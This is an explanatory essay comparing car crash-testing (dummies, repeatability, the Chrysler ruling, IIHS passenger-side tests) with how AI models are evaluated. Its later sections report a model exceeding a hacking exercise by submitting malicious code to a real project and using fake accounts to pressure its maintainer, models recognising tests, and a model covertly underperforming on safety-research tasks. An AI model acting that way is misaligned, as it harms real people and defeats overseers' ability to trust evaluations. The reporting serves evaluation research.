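Those crashes could help answer a complaint from some American carmakers that the new dummy may exaggerate the risk of injury and make belts and air bags look less effective than they are. Chris O'Connor, whose company Humanetics makes the dummy, says that a woman's rounder pelvis doesn't hold a seat belt the way a man's does. He has a commercial interest, since a single dummy can cost more than $1 million, according to Michigan Public's *The female crash test dummy has been a long time coming* (2025). But the anatomical difference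 is real, and a scaled-down male pelvis can't reproduce it.

NHTSA said in November 2025 that it would start using the THOR-05F dummy in its rating program in 2027–2028. That timetable is now in doubt because in August 2026 the agency proposed a new ten-year plan, through 2035, that would delay its updated crashworthiness ratings by two years. PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of the proposal, gives no date for the dummy. NHTSA accepted comments on the proposal until October 16.

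The delay may also affect a simpler improvement that would require no new dummy. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations*, the plan for 2024 to 2028, included moving the existing small female dummy into the driver's seat for the frontal rating test. Congress could also force faster change through the She Drives Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the most advanced dummies available, including a female one.

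### Computer models of the body

A laboratory can't afford to run a crash test for every combination of age, sex, height, weight and seating position, but a computer can simulate thousands. Human body models divide bones, organs and flesh into small pieces and calculate how each one moves and deforms. Engineers can change the shape of the pelvis or the thickness of the ribs without building anything. They can also directly estimate the strain on a rib.

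NHTSA supports a computer model of an average-sized woman, a size its physical crash tests don't include. Its researchers have used models of both sexes to study how the skeleton and seating position affect chest injuries, and to look for belts and air bags that protect both men and women. In another project, researchers used CT scans to vary the shape of the rib cage and pelvis in their models, because two people of the same height and weight can have quite different skeletons.

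NHTSA has been reluctant to rely on simulations for ratings. It would need detailed models of each car, which manufacturers may not want to share, and it says it couldn't verify them. Euro NCAP partly avoids this problem by having manufacturers run the simulations and then comparing some of the results with physical tests. For crashes on the side away from the driver, it now picks the physical tests at random from the simulations a company submitted, so the company can't prepare only a few cases carefully.

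Most of the simulations that count towards Euro NCAP's 2026 ratings use virtual copies of dummies, with the same unrealistic ribs and joints. Manufacturers must also submit results from human body models to be eligible for full marks, but these results won't affect the score until 2029 at the earliest. The first of these models represent an average man in the driver's seat.

Human body models depend on the same kind of evidence as dummies. Before Euro NCAP accepts a model, its developer must show that it reproduces the results of a wide range of cadaver tests. NHTSA says it still needs more frontal cadaver tests for average-sized women, and it is collecting data from women over 70 and women with obesity. Until those results are available, engineers can simulate these women in a crash, but they can't be confident that the predicted injuries are right.

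## Whom simulated users represent in AI tests

Engineers check crash dummies against cadavers, but AI testers seldom check their simulated users against people.

### Three stand-ins for a user

The simplest stand-in for a user is a fixed prompt, written in advance and sent to every model. AILuminate, the benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues describe, for example, sends one prompt in US English, grades one reply and applies the same standard everywhere.

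A fixed prompt makes models easy to compare, but it leaves out everything the user does after the first message and much of what the user does before it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that in medical test cases, someone has already picked out the relevant symptoms and described them clearly. Real patients have to do this themselves, usually with a doctor asking questions. The grader of a fixed prompt also knows little about who is asking. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of 15,555 real health conversations in four countries of the Global South, rated about one in five as high-risk when it scored the replies in isolation. But the same advice may be harmless for one user and dangerous for another.

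A scripted persona gives the simulated user a character. *BayesBench* (2026) presents medical cases through four kinds of patient: one describes the symptoms accurately, one exaggerates them, one plays them down and one insists on their own diagnosis. The script leaves out whatever its writer didn't think of. Real people also don't keep to one type, and a man may exaggerate his headache but hide how much he drinks.

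The third stand-in is another model, which is given a goal and a description of a person and then improvises. It can answer follow-up questions, so the test can run for many turns, but nobody knows in advance whether it will behave like the person described. Some tests combine a script with a model. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a script sets when each of 30 invented people becomes more distressed, and a model writes their messages.

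### A medical test with 1,298 people

An Oxford-led study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared simulated users with real people. It appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

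The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults and randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and ran 300 conversations in which a model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
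|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, with the control group's odds of doing so 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost both from people to the models and from the models to people. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people began with only part of the necessary information, and 7 of them added more later. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and about a third of these were correct. People were poor at picking out the correct ones. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one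 got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

The simulated patients reproduced at most 57% of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing a course of action. They also poorly predicted which scenarios would cause trouble. A slope of 1 would mean that people's scores rose by 10 points whenever simulated patients' scores did. The three models' slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for courses of action. For conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so there was no relationship.

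The slopes for courses of action are low partly because the simulated patients were so uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly, whereas people's scores fell in between. The slopes are also imprecise, because there were only ten scenarios per model. But exam questions, the usual way to test medical knowledge, did no better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while the people using it scored below 20%.

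The participants were acting out a scenario, without the pain or fear of a real patient. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well help people more. To do so, they would have to be better at getting information from people, and a test that supplies the complete case can't measure that.

### How a simulated user can make a test easier

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in customer service. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 airline and retail requests to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. Testing with only the most lenient simulator would therefore have missed about two-fifths of the agent's failures (14.2/36.4 = 39%).

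Most simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators often gave a name, email address and order number straight away, while a person might write only that she needed help with a return. Such simulated users make the test less severe, as a crash-test dummy would if its ribs were stronger than any passenger's.

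Giving the simulator better instructions doesn't easily correct this. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to copy the habits they had found in people, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Four models trained specially to imitate people erred in the other direction. The agent did worse with them than with real customers, probably because the models couldn't follow the instructions for their role.

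Simulators seem more convincing in coding work. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of their judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But even when a simulator's messages look real, an agent may succeed more often with it than with real users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that none of four existing sets of checks detected a simulated user biased toward one agent, although the bias changed the agents' ranking. Using several simulators is of limited help because they may agree by sharing the same error, as *Wrong Together* (2026) explains.

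### Speakers of other languages and dialects

More than half of ChatGPT's active adult users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. A safety grade based on English prompts is only indirect evidence of how safe the model is for these users.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two open models in ten languages by government AI institutes. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English but stayed within about 10–15% of it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a sharper contrast in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 prompts in English and 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The size of that gap is uncertain because finding no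 unsafe replies in 75 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 4%, and because another model labelled the replies.

An average over many models can hide a large gap between languages in one of them. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave 14 models harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese and scored the replies from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). Two models got perfect scores only because filters blocked every prompt before the model received it. The other 12 scored on average just 0.03 lower over all four languages than in English. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. Even that overall score understates the gap, because a quarter of the prompts were in English, which implies a score of about 0.49 in the other three languages.

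Models can also be less safe in English than in other languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave less harmful help in Korean than in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Testers therefore can't estimate the risk in another language by subtracting a fixed amount from the English score. Similarly, scaling the male dummy's limits by a fixed ratio may give the wrong limit for a woman's chest.

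Translating the English prompts is also a form of scaling. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation is not enough, because prompts have to fit the language and culture. In some of the models Lee and colleagues tested, replacing American institutions with Korean ones partly undid the effect of the Korean language, which a tester who had only translated the words would have missed.

Differences within English can be just as large. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete online shopping tasks with an AI agent. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants overall, but 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Simulated users were also less accurate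 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, off by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

### Children and teenagers

Children's share of AI use is largely unknown. OpenAI leaves people under 18 out of its usage figures, so researchers depend on surveys, which don't always separate children from adults. For example, the estimate that 5.4 million young Americans have used generative AI for mental-health advice covers ages 12 to 21.

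Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Scores for how well the replies suited a child rose by between 8.6% and 46.8% when the wording hinted that a child was asking, and by another 9.9% to 30.4% when the prompt gave the age. Stating the age makes the test easier for the model, but a child who just types a question won't state it. In longer simulated conversations, quality dropped by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale.

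*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) is closer to the scaled-down dummy. It simulates children using a language model with different settings for each stage of development. The researchers avoided real children because they didn't want to expose them to unsafe systems. This is a good reason, similar to the taboo on experiments with child cadavers. But changing a model's settings doesn't establish that its messages reflect a child's misunderstandings, trust or persistence. Researchers could compare them with messages real children have written during harmless tasks, such as homework.

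A child can also be the target of a dangerous request. *CAREBench* (2026) covers children who need protection and adults who want to harm them, and it found significant gaps in every leading model. Testing only with a simulated child would leave out requests from these adults.

### People in mental distress

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined real use of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six (1%) that involved suicide or self-harm. The share is probably lower for general chatbots, since people come to Ash for emotional support.

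The researchers also ran published tests on Ash and six general models. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave potentially harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for the general models. On two other test sets, all the models scored close to 100%, so those sets could no longer distinguish between them. Real users were harder to understand than the test prompts. One user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours, which Ash's safety classifier missed.

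Ash gave crisis contacts in all six of the conversations about suicide or self-harm, but six conversations are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 39%, at which Ash would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all six. An audit of 20,000 conversations is more informative. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot gave no crisis contacts in three of them. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

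Tests with simulated patients have weaker evidence behind them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used models to play people with conditions such as psychosis and mania in conversations with nine chatbots. The researchers caution that the simulated patients are approximations and have not been calibrated against real patients. Crash-test dummies, by contrast, were calibrated using data from cadaver tests.

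Tests with fixed prompts can also reward too much caution if they count only missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies but judged the urgency correctly in only 45.5% and 42.9% of the 112 cases. On average, they rated cases as too urgent.

Many people belong to more than one of these groups. *EMPATH* (2026) tests emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish because Mexico's crisis services, idioms and indirect ways of expressing distress differ from those in English-speaking countries. A general test in Spanish and a distress test in English could both miss a failure that affects a distressed Mexican user.

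### When a gap comes from exposure

A difference in outcomes between groups of users doesn't prove that a model treats them differently. Women's higher injury risk in crashes comes partly from driving smaller cars, and groups of AI users may likewise differ in which models they use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found that "mini" versions of OpenAI's models gave riskier health advice than the full-sized ones. If people in one country mostly use a free service that runs on a mini model, they will get riskier advice even if each model answers everyone alike.

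Groups may also ask about different things. Suppose teenagers ask about drugs in 1 in 50 conversations and adults in 1 in 500, and the model fails on 2% of these questions from each group. Teenagers then encounter ten times as many failures per conversation, but a test that gave both groups the same questions would show no gap.

Testers need both measurements. Giving different people the same tasks, as Seshadri and colleagues did, shows whether the system serves some of them worse, and usage data show who encounters the failures most often. If the system serves speakers of one dialect worse, it may need training on that dialect. In the drug-question example, it needs better answers to those questions for everyone.

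### Whether testers can afford to test every group

Ten languages, four age bands and three mental states make 120 combinations, and adding dialect or education would make more. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most of their groups and gave each person four tasks. At that size, a success rate of 45% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 160 people per group, or 19,200 people for all 120 combinations.

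Paying participants needn't be the main expense. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Testers also need experts to write the cases, translators, and people to judge the replies. Vij and colleagues needed more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to cover ten languages. So it is true that nobody can afford to test every combination with people.

Testers can instead choose groups by measured risk. NHTSA doesn't have a dummy for every body type either, and it added a small female dummy because small people were being hurt. AI testers could run cheap simulations for many groups, combine the results with usage data and incident reports, and save human tests for groups with high exposure or high failure rates. Hindi speakers would be a sensible early choice, because every chatbot in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) did worst on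 news questions in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

With this approach, a simulation may miss the groups that need closer testing. *PrivacySIM* (2026) found that models default to an average user when they get no description of the person. Testing a few randomly chosen groups each year would catch some of the risks that the simulations miss.

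Testers can also report results by group, which takes little extra work once they have the data. They should give the number of trials with each result, because scores for small groups are erratic. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the highest unsafe rate for any language, 24%, comes from six unsafe replies out of 25 and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 45%.

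Developers can make simulated users more realistic without running a large trial. *SIM-UT* (2026) based its simulated patients on real conversations in Kenya, South Africa and India and had local teams check them. It still recommends monitoring the chatbots after release, because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

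## Repeatable tests and products designed to pass them

Real users make an AI test more realistic but harder to repeat, because each user behaves differently. Repeatability matters most when failing a test carries a penalty. Carmakers challenged NHTSA in court over repeatability in the early 1970s and won on that point.

### What "objective" means

The 1966 law behind NHTSA's standards requires the agency to state them "in objective terms". In the 1972 Chrysler case, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted this to mean that a test must give identical results when testers exactly duplicate the conditions. The court also required a rational procedure for deciding whether a car complies, with the decision based on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

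The dummy in Standard 208 didn't meet this definition. NHTSA had borrowed its specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which wrote it for research. The specification allowed anything from a very stiff neck to a very flexible one, which changes the forces on the head, and it left a lot of latitude in how the chest and head were built. Two dummies that met it could give different readings in the same crash, so a car could pass the manufacturer's test and fail the government's.

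NHTSA promised to issue a better specification later. Until then, it said it wouldn't hold a failed test against a company if the company's own test showed a pass and differences between the dummies had caused the conflicting results. The judges rejected both answers. The second would have required officials to decide why two dummies gave different results, which is a matter of opinion. The majority held that the government may force companies to develop a new safety device, but not to develop the instrument for measuring it at the same time. It struck down the dummy specification and told NHTSA to delay the requirement for automatic protection until a reasonable time after it had issued a new specification.

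Judge Miller dissented from this part of the ruling. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable". In his view, the injury limits were the standard, and the dummy was just a way of checking compliance that the agency and the industry could improve together. He also showed that the majority's definition excluded too much. In the rollover test, no part of the dummy could end up outside the car. Anyone can see whether it has, but no instrument measures this, so the test would not count as objective under that definition.

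Miller warned that the ruling would "postpone indefinitely" a device that could save many lives. Air bags became compulsory only in the 1990s, though NHTSA's own postponements may have delayed them more than the ruling did. The majority had the better argument on fairness, because a company could have faced large fines over a car that had passed the company's own test.

### Fourteen Chevrolet Citations

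Even with a better dummy, crash tests were less repeatable than the court's definition requires. *Results, Analysis and Conclusions of NHTSA's 35 MPH Frontal Crash Test* (Machey and Gauthier, 1984) describes a trial in which three laboratories crashed 14 Chevrolet Citations at 35 mph. The cars had come off the same production line one after another. *Repeatability of Frontal Offset Crash Tests* (Meyerson, Zuby and Lund) reports that the testers even welded the seats in position.

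Later analyses cover 12 of the crashes, four at each laboratory. The driver's head injury reading averaged 685, and the limit at the time was 1,000. The highest reading was 954, and the lowest was 495 or 522, depending on the analysis. One laboratory consistently got the highest readings and another the lowest, and nobody could establish why.

Small differences in the dummies' paths explain some of the spread. The cars had no air bags, so in most crashes the driver dummy's head hit the rim of the steering wheel, but not always in the same place. In two crashes it missed the wheel. On the passenger's side, the buckling floor sometimes pushed the dummy's knee up into its head.

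GAO calculated from this spread that any reading between 781 and 1,219 was statistically indistinguishable from 1,000. It used the same 219-point margin to compare two cars. That margin is too small for comparing two single crashes, because both readings vary. It should be √2 times as large, or about 310 points.

Chance variation between crash tests weakens part of NHTSA's case for its 35 mph rating test. NHTSA crashed one 1980 Citation at 35 mph and another at 40 mph. The head injury reading at 40 mph was 194 points higher than at 35 mph and only 39 points over the limit. Chance could easily produce differences of that size, so another Citation might well have met the limit at 40 mph. The fuel system also failed in the 40 mph crash, which was separate evidence that this speed was too much for the car.

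Star ratings also varied between tests of the same model. GAO compared NHTSA's results for 119 models with the manufacturers' own tests, which followed essentially the same procedure. The two sources agreed on 55% of driver ratings and 45% of passenger ratings, and 8% differed by two stars or more. The manufacturers' ratings were higher than NHTSA's in 70 cases and lower in 50, which is at most weak evidence that companies submitted only flattering results.

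Offset tests seem to be more consistent. Meyerson and colleagues at IIHS compared repeated 40 mph crashes of seven models. For most models, the damage and the head injury readings were similar both times. One exception was an Infiniti Q45, in which a beam at the front buckled in the first crash but stayed straight in the second and was driven back into the footwell. Air bags probably made the head readings steadier than in the Citations, because the exact spot where a head lands matters less on a cushion than on a steel rim.

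### Strengthened on one side

To make results repeatable, testers fix the conditions and publish them, so manufacturers know exactly which crash to prepare for. One complaint about the American rating test is that companies tune their cars for 35 mph. The clearest evidence of designing for a test comes from IIHS's small-overlap test, which at first hit only the driver's side.

After the test began in 2012, 13 manufacturers changed the structures of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a Good rating. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran the same 40 mph test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with Good ratings.

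| Model | Result on the passenger's side | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Nearly identical |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Similar |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
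| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

The RAV4's door came open, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, the left and right sides of those two models looked different. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, so their makers had probably used stronger or thicker metal on the driver's side only. The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be due to chance.

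IIHS also ran its older 40% overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Manufacturers sell many of their models in countries that drive on the left, where testers hit that side. Only IIHS ran a small-overlap test. The RAV4 was therefore weak only in the crash that nobody tested, most likely because it was designed for the tests.

IIHS admits that it encouraged companies to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. This was reasonable, since every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. But more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

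IIHS then added a passenger-side test. From the 2018 model year, a car had to score Good or Acceptable on this test to win the institute's top award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. The test uses dummies in both front seats. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, had suggested including a driver dummy after seeing that belts and air bags restrained it poorly in passenger-side crashes.

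*IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that none of the midsize cars in the first round had a structure rated Poor or Marginal. The earlier study covered small SUVs, so the two sets of results don't show how much any model improved.

### Testing anywhere within a range

Euro NCAP wants to make its tests harder for manufacturers to design cars around. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, told journalists that for 30 years it had mainly used "single point" tests, which for crashes meant "one speed, one overlap". A manufacturer that wants five stars will optimise its car for those points. "It's the downside of Euro NCAP, I would say," he said (Smy, *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*).

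He plans to move to "domain definition", in which Euro NCAP would publish a range of speeds and configurations, then test "whatever we think is interesting to test" within that range.

The 2026 rules start with systems that prevent crashes, such as automatic braking. Van Ratingen's talk *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2025) outlines the procedure. Manufacturers predict how a car will perform at various speeds and overlaps, by day and by night, and Euro NCAP verifies the predictions. It also tests less standard conditions, such as a narrower overlap, and accepts somewhat worse performance there. It relies on manufacturers' declarations for the effects of weather and visual clutter. To check whether cars read speed limits correctly, testers drive 2,000 km on public roads in several countries.

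Random checks are better at catching widespread exaggeration than exaggeration limited to a few conditions. If a company overstates its car's performance in 10% of conditions, twenty random checks have an 88% chance of including at least one of those conditions (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it overstates performance in only 1% of conditions, the chance falls to 18%.

Van Ratingen wants crash tests to move in the same direction, but they are harder to vary because each one destroys a car. For now, Euro NCAP supplements them with sled tests and simulations that use different speeds, dummy sizes and seating positions.

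### When a car avoids the test

Varying the speed doesn't help if the vehicle never gets into the situation being tested. Waymo engineers ran into this problem when they put one of their driverless cars through Euro NCAP and NHTSA track tests, as Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues describe in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*.

In one test, a child-sized mannequin moves out from behind two parked cars. The Waymo car detected the mannequin before the parked cars hid it, and slowed down early, so the emergency never happened. It also slowed for the parked cars and for a nearby intersection. To create the intended emergency, the engineers parked two more vehicles in the way, blocked the view underneath, covered the track's signs and deleted the intersection from the car's digital map. In another test, they had a vehicle cut in 3 metres ahead instead of 7.5. The car avoided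 a collision in every run.

Schnelle and colleagues argue that fixed track tests are poorly suited to testing automated driving. An automated car responds to the whole road scene, and a track can reproduce only a tiny share of the possible scenes. Track equipment can't safely stage the most severe collisions between cars. A software update can make a result obsolete, and a map drawn specially for the track could distort the result or help a company cheat. Schnelle and colleagues prefer simulations with thousands of variations and driving on public roads.

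They are right that these tests miss much of what keeps an automated car safe, which is avoiding emergencies. But Waymo has an interest in the outcome, and its alternative is harder for outsiders to check. An independent laboratory can buy a mannequin and park two cars, but it would need Waymo's help to run the driving software in a simulator. The judges in the Chrysler case would probably have objected to a standard that depended on that help.

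### Chance, leaked questions and full marks

Most AI stress tests would not meet the court's definition of objective, because a model can answer the same request differently each time and a person or another model usually judges the answer.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how much results can vary between runs. In this hacking exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A tester would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong in one run, and a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong in five.

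Testers can still get a repeatable result if they measure the failure rate over many runs instead of the outcome of one. The rate here was 21%, but with 43 runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 36%. Testers could also make the model always choose its most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness. This resembles welding the Citations' seats in place. The results are steadier, but they cover only one of the many ways the model might behave.

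Leaked questions cause a different kind of error. Once testers publish a benchmark, its questions and answers spread online, and developers may collect them as training data, often without meaning to. This probably helped GPT-6 Astra do much better on older software flaws than on recent ones.

Leaking a test's answers is worse in one respect than designing a product to pass the test. The RAV4's reinforced side did protect the driver in a small-overlap crash, but a model that has memorised a leaked answer may be unable to solve even a slightly different problem. Leaked answers also make a model look more dangerous in a test of hacking skill, but safer in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

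A test can also stop being informative because nearly every product does well. Three-quarters of the cars that Euro NCAP rated in the past six years got five stars. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* scored within about two percentage points of each other. On a test of 544 questions, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so chance could account for most of the differences between these models.

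Random variation in test results matters more as the real differences between cars shrink. In NHTSA's 1979 rating tests, head injury readings ranged from 521 to 4,513, so an error of a few hundred points would seldom have made one of the best cars look like one of the worst. By 1993, the range was 273 to 1,459, and the same error could have moved a car from the middle of the rankings to near the top.

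### Models that recognise a test

Products can also be built to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. An AI model may also behave differently during a test without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial.

The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also wrote down less of its reasoning, so it may have detected tests more often than it mentioned them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concluded that this made its own results much less informative. In separate tests of whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research, AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected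 the test.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. A model that treats its environment as simulated may take actions it would otherwise avoid. That may have happened in the July exercise. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute had left internet access on, which was its usual practice at the time, and had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. It says no real-world harm resulted.

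AISI replayed the situation in a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 did this, and published its findings in October 2026. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found that the model's reasoning often contained invalid arguments that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies showed the same pattern less strongly.

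In the replays, the model correctly concluded that its targets were simulated, but it had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. The attacks in the replays are therefore still relevant to how it would treat real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, and the July incident supports this recommendation.

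Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. In its earlier study of similar incidents, Anthropic found that this kind of biased reasoning had declined across its models and suggested that updated training was responsible.

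Both explanations could be true. Testers could learn more by making the scenario gradually more realistic. If the attack rate rises as the model mentions testing less, the model's recognition of the test was probably keeping the rate down. If the rate stays low, better training becomes a more likely explanation. Neither result would be conclusive, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

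Models may also respond to a task's stated purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, but about 16% in matched tasks presented as research into making models more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Testers who always describe a task the same way will get consistent scores but miss a difference like this.

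### What the remedies cost

Testers have several ways to make a test harder to prepare for or recognise, but each makes the results less fair or harder to compare.

| Remedy | Cost in fairness | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test items | Developers can't check a result they dispute | Scores from before and after a leak don't match |
| Random draws from a published range | One product may get a harder draw than another | Products face different conditions |
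| Surprise retests | A product may do worse by chance | Results come from different dates and versions |
| Checks against field data | A company with riskier customers looks worse | Products have different users and uses |

Secret questions protect best against leaks, but they conflict most directly with the Chrysler ruling. The court wanted a manufacturer to be able to run the government's test itself and get the same result. Testers can reduce the unfairness by publishing sample questions and the scoring method, then releasing the secret questions once they have replaced them. Testers also need a way to stop developers from recording the questions during the test, since a commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers.

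A published range of test conditions fits the ruling much better. The court required identical results when testers duplicate the conditions, but it didn't require testers to announce the exact conditions in advance. Standard 208 works partly this way, because a car has to protect belted dummies at any speed up to 35 mph. For an AI test, the range could cover the number of attempts, the tools, the language and the type of user.

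Random draws make scores depend more on luck. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of the conditions, and testers draw 20 conditions for each. Each model has about a one-in-eight chance of passing all 20 and about the same chance of failing four or more, so two equally safe models could easily get very different scores. Testers can avoid this by giving every model the same draw, but then they have to test all the models at about the same time, before the conditions leak, and developers release their models on different days.

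Surprise retests work best when testers use an ordinary customer account, so that the developer can't supply a specially prepared version. They also reveal changes made after the first test. But testers must decide in advance how much worse a result has to be to count as a change in the model. If Mythos 5's true failure rate was 21%, another 43 runs would usually produce 4 to 14 failures even if the model hadn't changed.

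Field data are the hardest to game, because a product in ordinary use has no test to recognise. Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust on the road. However, users face the risk before the data can be collected, which is acceptable when a system misreads a speed limit but not when it helps someone make a biological weapon.

Testers can limit these problems by keeping a fixed public test and also running a varied or secret version. The public test lets anyone check and compare results, and the gap between the two scores gives a rough measure of how far a developer has prepared for the test. The two versions have to be equally difficult, or the gap will partly reflect the difference in difficulty. IIHS's comparison was unusually clean because it hit the other side of the same SUVs at the same speed.

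## Who sets the level for cars, and who could set it for AI

Testers who keep their questions secret or draw conditions at random have more discretion than testers who run a fixed public test, so it matters more who they are and whom they answer to. Four kinds of organisation set severity levels for cars: a regulator, a government rating program, an insurer-funded institute, and a consortium of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups.

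### A regulator under Congress and the courts

NHTSA sets the legal minimum, and taxpayers fund its work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026), NHTSA publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, reviews them and issues a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later. If it changes the proposal in ways the public couldn't reasonably have expected, it has to ask for comments again. Opponents can sue over the final rule, as carmakers did over the crash dummy in the 1970s and consumer groups did over the 25 mph air bag test.

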